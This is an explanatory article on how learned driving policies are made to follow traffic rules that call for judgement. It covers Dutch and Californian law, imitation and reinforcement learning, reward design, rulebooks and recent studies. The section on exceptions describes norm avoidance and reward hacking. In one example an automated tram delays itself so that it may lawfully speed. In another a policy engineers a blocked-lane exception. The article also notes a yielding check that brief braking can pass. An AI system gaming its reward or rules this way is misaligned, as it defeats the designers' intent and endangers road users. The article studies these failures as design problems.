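# Learned driving policies and traffic rules that cannot be fully written down

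## Traffic rules that call for judgement, and how a driving policy is learned

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a car without a human driver. Its driving policy maps the observed traffic situation to a manoeuvre or control action. Engineers used to write this policy as program code, but developers now commonly train it on recorded driving or in simulation. Like a human driver, the system has to obey traffic law. Much of that law is precise, such as the rule to stop at a red light. The rest consists of qualitative rules, which use terms that need judgement, such as "careful", "reasonable" or "impede", and give no measurable threshold.

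Police stopped an early self-driving car over a qualitative rule on 12 November 2015. An officer in Mountain View, California, noticed cars stacking up behind a Google prototype that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, and had it pull over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google’s self-driving car* (2015). Google had capped its prototypes at 25 mph for safety. It was the first reported police stop of a Google car in more than 1.2 million miles of testing, according to the Mountain View Voice (2015). The officer wrote no ticket. In a statement reprinted in Inverse's *Google's Driverless Car Is Pulled Over for Driving Too Slowly*, the police said the officer wanted to learn how the car chose its speeds and to educate its operators about impeding traffic. The rule, *Section 22400* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), forbids driving so slowly "as to impede or block the normal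 and reasonable movement of traffic", except when the low speed is necessary for safe operation, caused by a gradient or required by law.

Whether the car broke this rule is open to argument. The police also considered it lawful for the car to travel at that speed, as Korosec (2015) reported in *Here's What Happens When Google's Self-Driving Car Drives Too Slow*. Streetsblog (2015) argued that two other lanes were free for anyone who wanted to pass, on a road with a bad record of pedestrian deaths. The answer depends on how long the queue was, how easily the drivers in it could change lanes, and whether a cap that Google chose for its own prototype counts as "necessary for safe operation". The section gives no number for any of these. A second paragraph of the same section of the California Vehicle Code allows the state's transport department to survey a stretch of highway where slow driving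 keeps impeding traffic and post a minimum speed there, but the rule still calls for judgement on roads without a posted minimum.

### Precise and qualitative rules in Dutch law

Henry Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, discussed the Google car in a 2017 study of what Dutch traffic law requires of automated vehicles. He took the police to have found a violation, but their statement did not go that far. The Netherlands has two main sets of traffic rules. The Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations of 1990 contain the concrete instructions, such as who gives way at a junction, where one may park and what each sign means. The Road Traffic Act of 1994 is a statute that ranks above them, and its Article 5 forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. Prakken reads the two halves of the article as corresponding to the two purposes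 of all traffic law, safety and efficiency.

Article 5 is a fallback for dangerous or obstructive conduct that no specific rule mentions. Prakken uses it to cover the slow Google car. A speed limit sets a maximum but does not permit every lower speed, so a driver who crawls along breaks no speed rule but still violates Article 5. The article is also an implicit exception to every specific rule. For example, a driver with a green light must still wait for a pedestrian who is on the crossing. Because the Act is a statute and the Regulations are not, Article 5 prevails whenever obeying a specific rule would create danger or obstruction. The Dutch legislature kept Article 5 when it later added Article 5a, published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2019). Article 5a covers drivers who deliberately break traffic rules to a serious degree and so endanger life.

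Other countries have much the same clause. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna to which most European states belong, requires road users to avoid behaviour likely to "endanger or obstruct traffic". Drivers must exercise "due and proper care" and must not impede others by "travelling abnormally slowly without proper cause". The United States is not a party, but California's rule is nearly the same, and the Arizona Legislature's *Minimum speed limits; requirement to turn off roadway* repeats California's phrase about normal and reasonable movement almost word for word.

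### Where the written rules run out

Four separate difficulties stand between a traffic code and a program that follows it.

The most familiar rules that call for judgement are those with vague terms. Under Article 68 of the Dutch Regulations, a driver must stop at a yellow light unless the car is so close that stopping is not "reasonably possible". A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in the second its driver takes to react. It then needs another 32 metres to stop if the driver brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, or 16 metres if the driver brakes hard, at twice that rate. Stopping is therefore physically possible from 30 metres away and comfortable from 46. Between those distances, whether stopping is reasonable depends on circumstances such as a wet road, standing passengers in a bus, or a van close behind. Drivers must also keep to the right "as much as possible", which nobody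 takes to mean driving against the kerb. Even a term that seems technical can have a vague definition. In the *Convention on Road Traffic*, giving way means not compelling other drivers to change direction or speed "abruptly".

Some rules also have exceptions that they do not mention. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a car whose lane is blocked, with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. If the car follows French law to the letter, it is stuck there, although human drivers get past such obstacles every day. One remedy is to write the exception down. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) describe a system with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an added layer that permits crossing to pass a stalled vehicle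 "if done with caution", so the written exception still contains a qualitative term.

People also disagree about which exceptions to allow. When the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reviewed British driving law for self-driving vehicles, they asked whether one should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. Of those who answered, 56% would let it mount the pavement to make way for an emergency vehicle and 52% to avoid an accident, according to IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019). Respondents to a consultation are not a representative sample of the public, but such an even split suggests that there is no agreed list of exceptions to program into a car.

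Conflicts between rules are the easiest of the four to resolve, because lawmakers foresaw many of them. In the Netherlands, traffic signs outrank general rules, lights outrank signs on giving way, and a police officer's directions outrank both. The Vienna treaty has a similar order. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of driving questions in which two to five rules conflict, puts pedestrians' lives first and emergency vehicles second, ahead of officers, lights, signs and road markings. Lawmakers did not settle every conflict. Dutch drivers who change lanes or join a main carriageway must give way to all other traffic, and the Supreme Court had to establish in 2002 that this duty overrides the other priority rules. Ranking the rules also doesn't help when the two purposes of Article 5 conflict, as they did for Google when a lower speed that was meant to be safer held people up.

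Unwritten customs are harder to specify. Drivers on a busy road let merging cars in one at a time, even where no law requires it. At a four-way stop, they creep forward to show that they mean to go. A car that never creeps forward might wait forever, as Manas and colleagues point out, but creeping too early can itself be a violation. Prakken gives the example of a line of cars all travelling slightly above the speed limit, where matching their speed is illegal but socially acceptable. Prakken concludes that an automated car should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one of several influences on its conduct. How far a car should follow custom is disputed. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports expert interviews that produced advice both to adapt yielding to local norms and to uphold the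 law against unsafe local habits.

Prakken's study largely argues, however, that traffic law is *easier* for machines than most law. Traffic is fairly closed and predictable, drivers need clear rules to coordinate at speed, there is little legislation and it changes slowly, and a driver's state of mind hardly ever matters. Only a handful of Dutch provisions are truly open, and the specific regulations already spell out much of what "danger" in Article 5 means. McLachlan and colleagues agree in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) that road rules are far easier to formalise than any other field of law, although drivers also owe a general duty of "due care and attention". *LawBreaker* (2022), a tool that searches for situations in which an automated car breaks the law, could similarly express 37 of the 40 Chinese traffic rules relevant to vehicles in its formal language,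 and 21 were testable in existing simulators. But some of the 37 are vague and could be expressed only after the researchers chose a particular reading, so the count is a better measure of how many rules can be written formally than of how many have a settled meaning.

Few provisions are therefore qualitative, but they govern a large share of the difficult moments in driving, because a clause like Article 5 takes over when the specific rules do not cover the situation or following them would do harm.

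### Three ways to make a car obey the law

Prakken distinguished three design approaches. In the first, which he called regimentation, engineers guarantee lawful behaviour by building the system so that it cannot do certain things, and they check this mathematically before the car drives. This works as long as they can foresee what the car will meet, but in open traffic they can do so only partly or not at all.

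In the reasoning approach, the car has an explicit statement of the law and checks while driving whether an action is lawful. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), which takes up Prakken's list, describes an adviser of this type, with the rules kept separate from the driving software. More recently, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) encoded the junction rules of the British Highway Code in a restricted form of English that a computer translates into logic. Some of these rules are legal duties, marked MUST, such as stopping at a stop sign with a solid white line. Others are advice, marked "should", such as giving way to pedestrians waiting to cross the road the driver is turning into, though a court may still hold a breach of the advice against a driver. Before the car acts, its software queries the encoded rules,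 for instance on whether the car can enter the junction, and gets an answer with the grounds for it.

Sartor and Wyner accept that nobody can list every exception, so they let a rule yield if "there is an exception for the vehicle". The car may supply its own justification for the exception, such as rushing a patient to hospital, and a separate validator assesses it afterwards. In the sample code, any stated justification opens the exception. The logic shows where judgement is needed but does not supply it. Prakken had already identified this limit in general terms, arguing that logic handles priorities and listed exceptions well but cannot recognise that a new exception is needed or handle a condition as broad as "causing danger". He also did not expect past court decisions to fill the gap, since Dutch cases on traffic liability are too few and too inconsistent to guide a moving car.

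The remaining approach is training, in which the car learns lawful habits through practice without representing the law. Its makers test the result because they have no proof that it will drive lawfully. Prakken thought that the opacity of trained systems matters less here than in a courtroom, because the task is to produce acceptable driving and a log file can be consulted if something goes wrong. Later writers are more concerned about opacity, and Manas and colleagues consider the ability to explain a manoeuvre in legal terms crucial for liability and public trust.

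Prakken argues that the people who design and test a trained car still need a formal statement of the law. Suppose a tester sees a car in the left-hand lane of a Dutch motorway. The general rule is to keep right, but that duty lapses in a traffic jam and returns if an officer is waving cars to the right. Whether the car is in the correct lane therefore depends on which articles take priority over others, and working that out reliably over thousands of test runs requires a formal version of the rules. Without one, the developers' understanding of the law is only implicit in their choice of test scenarios, where gaps are hard to find. For vague terms, Prakken proposes that industry and government agree on a workable compliance policy as a standard, rather than attempt a full definition.

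### Learning to merge

Joining a motorway shows most clearly what training involves. A car on a slip road has to join a lane of steady traffic before the slip road ends. The law requires it to give way, but if it gives way to everyone, it stops at the end of the slip road and blocks the cars behind.

The *state* is the information the policy receives about the situation at a given moment, such as the car's own speed, the distance left on the slip road, and the positions and speeds of the cars in the next lane. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found states made of camera images, laser scans, bird's-eye maps or exact measurements taken from the simulator. The *action* is what the policy does next. It can be a choice from a short list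 (speed up, hold, slow down, move over) or a continuous setting of steering, throttle and brake. Some systems output a short planned path instead, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes. The policy is a function π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, and it might choose an action ten times a second. In practice it is a neural network, and training it means adjusting the great many numbers that its behaviour depends on.

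Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of a human or other expert driver. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the training data as a collection of journeys, each stored as a sequence of pairs that match the state the driver was in with the action the driver took. For the merge, one would collect thousands of human merges and adjust the network until its action in each recorded state is as close as possible to the human's. The method dates back at least to the late 1980s, when a neural network called ALVINN turned camera images directly into steering commands. It is appealing where custom matters, because people who merge well follow the unwritten rules whether or not they could state them.

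Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, in which the policy encounters states that differ from those in its training data. Human drivers reach the end of a slip road at nearly the speed of the traffic. If the policy accelerates slightly too little, it is soon a little slower than any driver in the recordings, so its next action is a worse guess and it falls further behind. It may end up at 40 km/h with 20 metres left, a situation the recordings do not contain. As a rough worst-case calculation, suppose the policy has a small chance ε of making an error at each of T steps, and that after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then about ε(T + (T−1) + … + 1), or roughly εT²/2. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per step and a merge of 100 steps, that is about five wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if each error stayed isolated. Better networks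 reduce ε, but errors can still compound. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) demonstrated the same failure in a driving policy built on the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without needing recordings of a driver. A number called the reward scores each step or journey in training, and the policy is adjusted to raise the total reward it collects. The reward therefore defines what the policy is trained to do. Formally, training aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count a little less.

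For the merge, suppose the designers deduct 1 point for every second before the car has joined, 5 points if it forces the car behind to brake hard, and 1,000 points for a collision. These figures are invented, and γ is ignored. Squeezing into the first gap takes four seconds and makes the follower brake hard, so it scores −9. Waiting for a wider gap takes seven seconds and disturbs nobody, so it scores −7, and the policy will learn to wait. If the designers cut the penalty for hard braking from 5 to 2, squeezing in scores −6 and the policy will learn to do that instead. But if the tight gap also carries a 1% risk of a collision, the average score for squeezing in falls by 10 to −16, and the policy will again learn to wait.

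At first the network acts almost at random, and most attempts end in a crash or a standstill. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm compares the total reward that followed each action with the total it had predicted from that state. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, then runs the next batch. Nobody has to label the right action for each state. The policy also encounters bad states that are missing from human recordings, including the slow car at the end of the slip road, and can learn how to get out of them.

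These crashes have to happen in simulation, where a program moves the traffic forward in small time steps and calculates how each car responds. The policy can learn only from these simulated responses. If the simulated car behind always brakes when another car pushes in, the policy learns that pushing in works and will keep doing it on real roads, where some drivers do not brake.

Reinforcement learning is attractive for qualitative rules because nobody has to define "impeding" in advance for every combination of gap, speed, weather and remaining road. A trained policy can respond to all of these together and change its behaviour gradually, as human drivers do, whereas a written rule needs a threshold. Manas and colleagues conclude that hard-coded traffic rules are often insufficient by themselves for ambiguities and exceptions, and that combining formal methods with learning is increasingly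 necessary. Reinforcement learning still requires legal judgement. In the merge above, somebody made that judgement before training began by choosing between a penalty of 5 and a penalty of 2.

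## Turning a vague rule into a reward

Choosing between a penalty of 5 points and one of 2 is the last step in translating a written rule into a reward. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides this work into two steps. Codification expresses the rule's structure in logic, including its conditions and their order in time. Concretisation defines each term so that a program can measure it. Concretisation is trivial for a speed limit but makes up most of the work for a qualitative rule.

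The British Highway Code occasionally gives a number for a vague phrase. Rule 226 requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", which it says generally means less than 100 metres. But the adviser program in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* takes "visibility seriously reduced" as a fact supplied by the car, so developers still have to decide when it holds. Most vague phrases come without a number. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, concluded that wording such as "take extra care" may need added common-sense rules before a machine can apply it.

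### Scoring a movement against a rule

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express the duty to keep a safe distance as "always, if another car is ahead in the same lane, the gap is at least the safe distance". Exceptions become extra conditions in the "if" part, such as that the other car has not just cut in. A drive either satisfies the formula or violates it. This is enough for a test, but it gives a learning policy little guidance, because slight and severe violations both count as failures.

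Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change continuously, adds a *robustness* value. The value is positive when a movement follows the rule and negative when it breaks the rule, and its size measures by how much. For the safe distance, the simplest robustness value is the actual gap minus the required gap. If the rule requires 40 metres, a gap of 45 metres scores +5 and a gap of 30 metres scores −10. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole drive, "and" takes the lowest score among the conditions it joins, and "or" takes the highest. So even a long formula yields a single number, which can serve as a reward.

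That number doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts. Since "always" keeps only the worst moment, a car that is 10 metres too close for one second scores the same as one that is 10 metres too close for a minute. Designers also have to put metres and kilometres per hour on a common scale before "and" can compare them. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that an error in the score of a basic term, such as "in the same lane", carries through to the score of the whole rule. To address this, it bases each term's score on the predicted probability that the term will hold in the near future.

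### Ranking rules with a rulebook

Robustness scores one rule at a time and does not settle which rule should yield when two conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts. They define a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. They advise designers to think hardest about what the car should do when it has to break the rule. For a limit of 45 km/h, a score of 0 or 1 is of little use, because once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down no longer improves the score. A better score is the time spent above the limit, optionally multiplied by the size of the excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid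 a collision still brakes.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. Suppose a car cannot stop before an obstacle but can swerve across a double line into an empty lane. If avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, the car swerves. The order can be partial, which leaves the developer free to choose where the rulebook sets no priority. Censi and colleagues think national regulators should ideally set the main priorities after public debate. They suggest learning details, such as the clearance around obstacles, from data to suit the local driving culture.

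The choice of ranking can have uncomfortable results. In one of their experiments, the planning software of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second registered two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way. The car was not at fault in that collision, but the impact was faster.

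### German motorway rules as a planner's cost

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) used both tools in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* to train a system on motorway rules. They adapted the actor-critic method, a common reinforcement learning design in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. They kept the critic but replaced the actor with a conventional motion planner, which generates candidate paths, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost.

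The planner plans only two seconds ahead, which is often too short. When a car overtaking a long truck approaches a no-overtaking sign, every path within that time is lawful until the car is too close to the sign to get back into the right-hand lane. The critic gives earlier warning. During training it receives the robustness of the rule as its reward, so it learns to give low values to states that tend to end in a violation. The planner then subtracts that value from the cost of each path, so a path that leads towards a violation has a higher cost before any rule is broken.

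Huang and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of three rules. In order of priority, the rules were keeping a safe distance, staying in the rightmost lane past a no-overtaking sign, and not driving faster than the traffic to the left. They also had to add a reward for progress. Without it, the critic's values fell as the car neared its destination, because fewer steps remained in which to earn reward. The traffic came from 100 scenes in drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings had no signs banning overtaking, so the team added them.

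The critic for the sign began to assign lower values to positions about 70 metres before it, and did so earlier in the left lane than in the right. A comparison planner that used only the current robustness reacted at 50 metres. Part of that difference may arise because the critic received the distance to the sign from up to 100 metres away and the comparison planner from only 50. The critic's predictions were unstable for the rule on passing slower traffic to the left. Huang and colleagues evaluated the system using maps of these values and training curves, but did not count each planner's violations. The study therefore shows that robustness can train a useful warning signal, but not how much more lawfully the car drives.

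The translation also changed the law in places. A sign that forbids overtaking became a formula that forbids being outside the rightmost lane at all. Huang and colleagues give the duty not to impede traffic as an example of a rule that depends too much on context for a pass-or-fail score, but it is not one of the three rules they trained on.

### Exceptions, and how a policy can exploit them

A rulebook can also handle a car stuck behind an obstacle next to a solid line. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) built 1,000 such scenes in the CARLA simulator. Their policy normally receives the full penalty for leaving its lane or the road. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the weight on both penalties drops from 1 to 0.1, while the collision penalty keeps its full weight. The remaining penalty still gives the policy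 an incentive to return to its lane.

The changing weights improved results when the policy planned short paths, but had no clear effect when it issued steering and acceleration commands directly. The best version completed most of the scenes, and it typically failed by pulling back into its own lane too early. The simulator signalled when the lane was blocked, so the system did not face the hardest legal question. On a real road, the car would have to distinguish a broken-down van from one waiting at a light.

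A learner can also bring about an exception in order to escape the rule, which Alcaraz (2026) calls norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In one of the thesis's examples, an automated tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is running late. If it earns reward for each passenger, it can wait at a stop to collect more passengers and then lawfully speed to make up the time. In Bogdoll and colleagues' setting, the equivalent would be a policy that pulls up behind a queue so that the detector reports a blocked lane. Norm avoidance is closely related to reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, as can also happen at traffic lights.

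Alcaraz's remedy is to record whether the learner itself caused the exception. The learner then ranks its options first by expected violations, then by their use of exceptions it caused, and only later by ordinary reward. In six test cases, a policy that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one, while three versions of the remedy did so in four, five and all six. The cases have only a handful of states each, and the most successful version must be told which states count as reaching a goal, so the remedy is far from ready for road traffic.

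### Three Highway Code rules in one reward

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) made the most complete attempt so far to turn qualitative rules into a reward, in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes a camera image and a text description of the car's state and produces a driving action and a written explanation. They first trained it on about 20,000 images from CARLA to imitate a program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. They then refined it by reinforcement learning with a reward built from three parts of the Highway Code.

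Rule 125 advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. Dagda and colleagues turn this into a highest acceptable speed, the minimum of four thresholds:

acceptable speed = min(layout, road users, weather, visibility)

Each threshold depends on what the car sees, so that a bend lowers the first and rain the third. Rule 126 tells drivers to leave enough room to stop safely if the vehicle in front slows or stops. It becomes a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four risk factors:

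required distance = base distance × max(traffic, visibility, road, vehicle)

Rule H, the hierarchy of road users, gives those who can do the most harm the greatest responsibility for reducing danger. Here it becomes a list of situations in which the car must yield, such as when a pedestrian is at a zebra crossing or is waiting to cross the road the car is turning into. In these situations the car has to begin slowing down.

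To score an action, a second vision model, which does not change during training, lists the relevant facts in the image, such as a wet road or a pedestrian at a crossing. A logic program works out which rules apply and with what thresholds. A simple model of the car's motion then predicts where the action would put the car a moment later, and the program checks that position and speed against the rules. Each applicable rule scores +1 if satisfied and −1 if violated, and rules that do not apply are left out. The reward is

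R = (sum of scores)/n + 0.05 × (rules satisfied)/n − (distance from the expert's action)²

where n is the number of rules that apply. The last term keeps the policy close to the driver it first copied.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. A car is travelling at 33 km/h behind another car on a wet road, and a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing. The four speed thresholds are 48, 32, 40 and 48 km/h, so the acceptable speed is the lowest, 32 km/h. The base stopping distance is 12 metres, and the largest risk factor is 2, for the wet road. The car therefore needs 24 metres, and it has 27. The expert's throttle setting was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all the actions steer straight ahead.

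Action A sets the throttle to 0.5. The car speeds up to 34 km/h, so it breaks the speed and yielding rules and satisfies only the distance rule. Its rule scores add up to −1, or −0.33 after division by three. Adding a bonus of 0.02 and subtracting 0.09 for departing from the expert gives a reward of about −0.41. Action B releases the throttle, and the car slows to 31 km/h. It satisfies all three rules, so its reward is 1 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 1.01, even though the expert did something else. The algorithm compares each action's reward with the average for the same scene, here 0.30, and makes B more likely and A less likely. In actual training, it compared four actions at a time.

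On about 3,600 test images, the best of three training variants improved on the imitation stage as follows.

| Check | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| All rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Yielding to pedestrians | 0% | 100% |
| Following distance (score from −1 to +1) | 0.75 | 0.80 |

After imitation, the policy never slowed for a pedestrian to whom it had to yield, but such scenes were so rare that they barely lowered the overall figure of 92.9%. The likely cause is the program it copied, whose description mentions no reaction to people waiting to cross. Dagda and colleagues likewise attribute the poor result on ice to demonstrations that did not follow the rule.

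Following distance barely improved, and its violation rate swung between 8% and 16% throughout training. A car can obey the other two rules largely by slowing down, but keeping the right gap also depends on what the driver in front does next. The policy also became more cautious. On straight roads, the best variant braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%.

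It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the rules. Dagda and colleagues retrained the best variant with one rule at a time missing from the reward. Without Rule H, violations of that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%, which they read as evidence that each rule produces its own behaviour. But violations of Rule H also rose to 5.4% when they removed the speed rule instead, and to 4.4% when they removed the distance rule. They do not say whether these are percentages of all images or only of those in which the car had to yield. If they are percentages of all images, 6.1% could be most of the cases in which the car had to yield. Otherwise, the policy learned to yield nearly as well without any reward for it, perhaps because it was braking more in general. A run with the imitation term alone would have helped to separate these explanations, particularly because the average throttle error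 fell from 47% to 19% in the second stage, which suggests that the first stage had left much to learn.

The tests were also offline. The policy predicted actions for recorded simulator scenes, so its mistakes never put it in a new situation and no other driver responded to it. The same vision model and logic program that supplied the reward also scored the test. If the vision model misses a pedestrian, the yielding rule does not apply, and the policy is not penalized for failing to yield, either in training or in the test. The vision model also labelled the road surface, and the icy-road result is puzzling because the paper describes its data as covering clear and rainy weather.

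### What the translation changes

The Highway Code does not contain the thresholds. Dagda and colleagues call their equations the framework's "numerical interpretation" of the rules, and another team could defend different equations. The 97.6% pass rate therefore measures agreement with one interpretation of three rules. A court deciding whether a driver went too fast for the conditions would not have to follow that interpretation.

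Because the formula uses only the largest risk factor, it requires no more distance for fog and ice together than for the worse of the two alone. Suppose a car needs 12 metres to stop, 6 while the driver reacts and 6 while the car brakes. If fog doubles the reaction distance, the total is 18 metres. If ice triples the braking distance, the total is 24. When both occur together, the car needs 12 + 18 = 30 metres, but the formula still gives 24. These figures are invented, but the shortfall arises whenever two hazards lengthen different parts of the stop. The speed rule has the same flaw, because it allows the same speed on a wet bend in fog as in the worst of those three conditions alone.

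The yielding rule changes in a different way, because its check tests only whether the car has started to slow down, which is easy to measure, and not whether the pedestrian got across. A car could pass the check by braking slightly, then drive through ahead of the pedestrian.

All three rules also encourage caution. The reward has no term for progress, smoothness or comfort. The speed rule sets a maximum but no minimum, so the Google car that held up traffic at 24 mph would have satisfied it. Only the imitation term discourages crawling, and only by comparison with what another program did. Prakken found two purposes in Dutch traffic law, safety and efficiency, and this reward covers only safety.

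The scores are cruder than the robustness values described above. A car 1 km/h over the acceptable speed gets the same −1 as a car 30 km/h over. Every rule also has equal weight, so failing to yield to a child brings the same penalty as following slightly too closely. The penalty for each violation is smaller in busier scenes, where more rules apply. Failing to yield lowers the reward by 2.05 when yielding is the only rule that applies, but by only 0.68 when all three apply. A rulebook would avoid this because it would rank the child first in every scene.

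### Checking the trade-offs in a reward

Calculations like this can expose a bad reward before anyone trains a policy on it. In the merging example with the lower penalty for hard braking, squeezing in scored one point higher than waiting. With a collision penalty of 1,000 points, this implies an acceptable crash rate that nobody chose, since squeezing in to save three seconds scores higher on average as long as it causes fewer than one crash per thousand merges.

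In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this sort of reasoning into eight checks and applied them to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine rewards they could calculate scores for, seven scored the crash higher.

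A finer check asks how much risk a reward accepts. It finds the probability of success, p, at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 100 and crashing halfway scores −50. Then p is one third, and a policy that crashes on two trips out of three is as good as no trip at all. If each trip is 10 km long, that is one collision every 10 km. To insist on a million kilometres between collisions, the designer would have to lower the score for a crash from −50 to about −10 million.

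Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply, but the others were meant for road driving.

Such low penalties have a practical purpose. A policy crashes often early in training, and if each crash subtracted millions of points, it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Even then, a competent policy has serious accidents too rarely to learn much from them.

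Their other main criticism is that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded the manner of driving instead of its results, for example by giving a car credit for staying in the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. Such hints speed up learning but can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining a reward for keeping to the lane with one for safety can produce a car that persistently follows others at low speed. Rules against impeding traffic forbid much the same behaviour. The survey still considers such hints useful in practice until a better way of learning emerges.

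Knox and colleagues also tried to write a reward term for obeying the law and found no obvious unit for it. Penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, but don't account for harm to other people. One solution they consider is to express everything in money, as governments already do when they value reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. The delay that a slow car causes to the drivers behind it could also be priced, although California's rule depends on whether the low speed was necessary, not on what it cost. In practice, designers settle such matters by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the policy drove acceptably.

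*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) sets priorities more systematically. It arranges the objectives in levels, as in a rulebook, and derives the weights from those levels, with higher levels weighted more heavily. The reward is still a single sum, so enough small gains at a low level can outweigh a loss at a high one. Delavari and colleagues criticise driving research in general for combining objectives this way, because the sum hides trade-offs that a deployed car would have to handle separately.

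*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) trains a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. It keeps the objectives separate and ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, does not treat any single ranking as right for every situation. Its algorithm starts from a default rulebook and swaps the priorities of groups of rules until the order matches people's judgements of sample drives as closely as possible.

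A strict ranking has its own drawback for qualitative rules. If risk always comes before progress, the slightest reduction in risk justifies any amount of waiting, and a car at a busy junction may never go. One solution, which Alcaraz mentions, is to accept any option within a set margin of the best on the higher objective and use the lower objectives to choose among those. The designer then has to choose the margin, which at a junction means deciding how much extra risk a car may take to avoid holding up the traffic behind it.

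## Learning to merge when other drivers must make room

The merging example with invented rewards assumed that a wider gap would appear after a few more seconds, but in dense traffic one may never appear. In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) simulated cars 4 metres long with gaps of half a metre to 3 metres between them. One car has 40 seconds to change lanes before a dead end. It doesn't fit into any existing gap, and the queue takes longer than 40 seconds to pass. The car can change lanes only if another driver slows down to open a gap, which depends partly on how the merging car moves.

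In the typical failure, a planner predicts where the other cars will go, treats the prediction as fixed, finds no free path and keeps the car where it is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Better predictions don't solve it, because if the other drivers see no reason to make room, even a perfect prediction contains no gap. The planner also has to consider how its car's movement will change what the other drivers do.

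Saxena and colleagues compared a reinforcement learning policy with a conventional planner that assumed other cars would hold their speed. The planner crashed when it checked too little of its path for collisions and froze when it checked too much. Its two best settings succeeded in 24% to 36% of runs among cooperative or mixed drivers and 18% to 23% among aggressive ones. The learned policy repeatedly edged into the target lane until it found a place, and succeeded in about 90% of runs among cooperative or mixed drivers and about 87% among aggressive ones.

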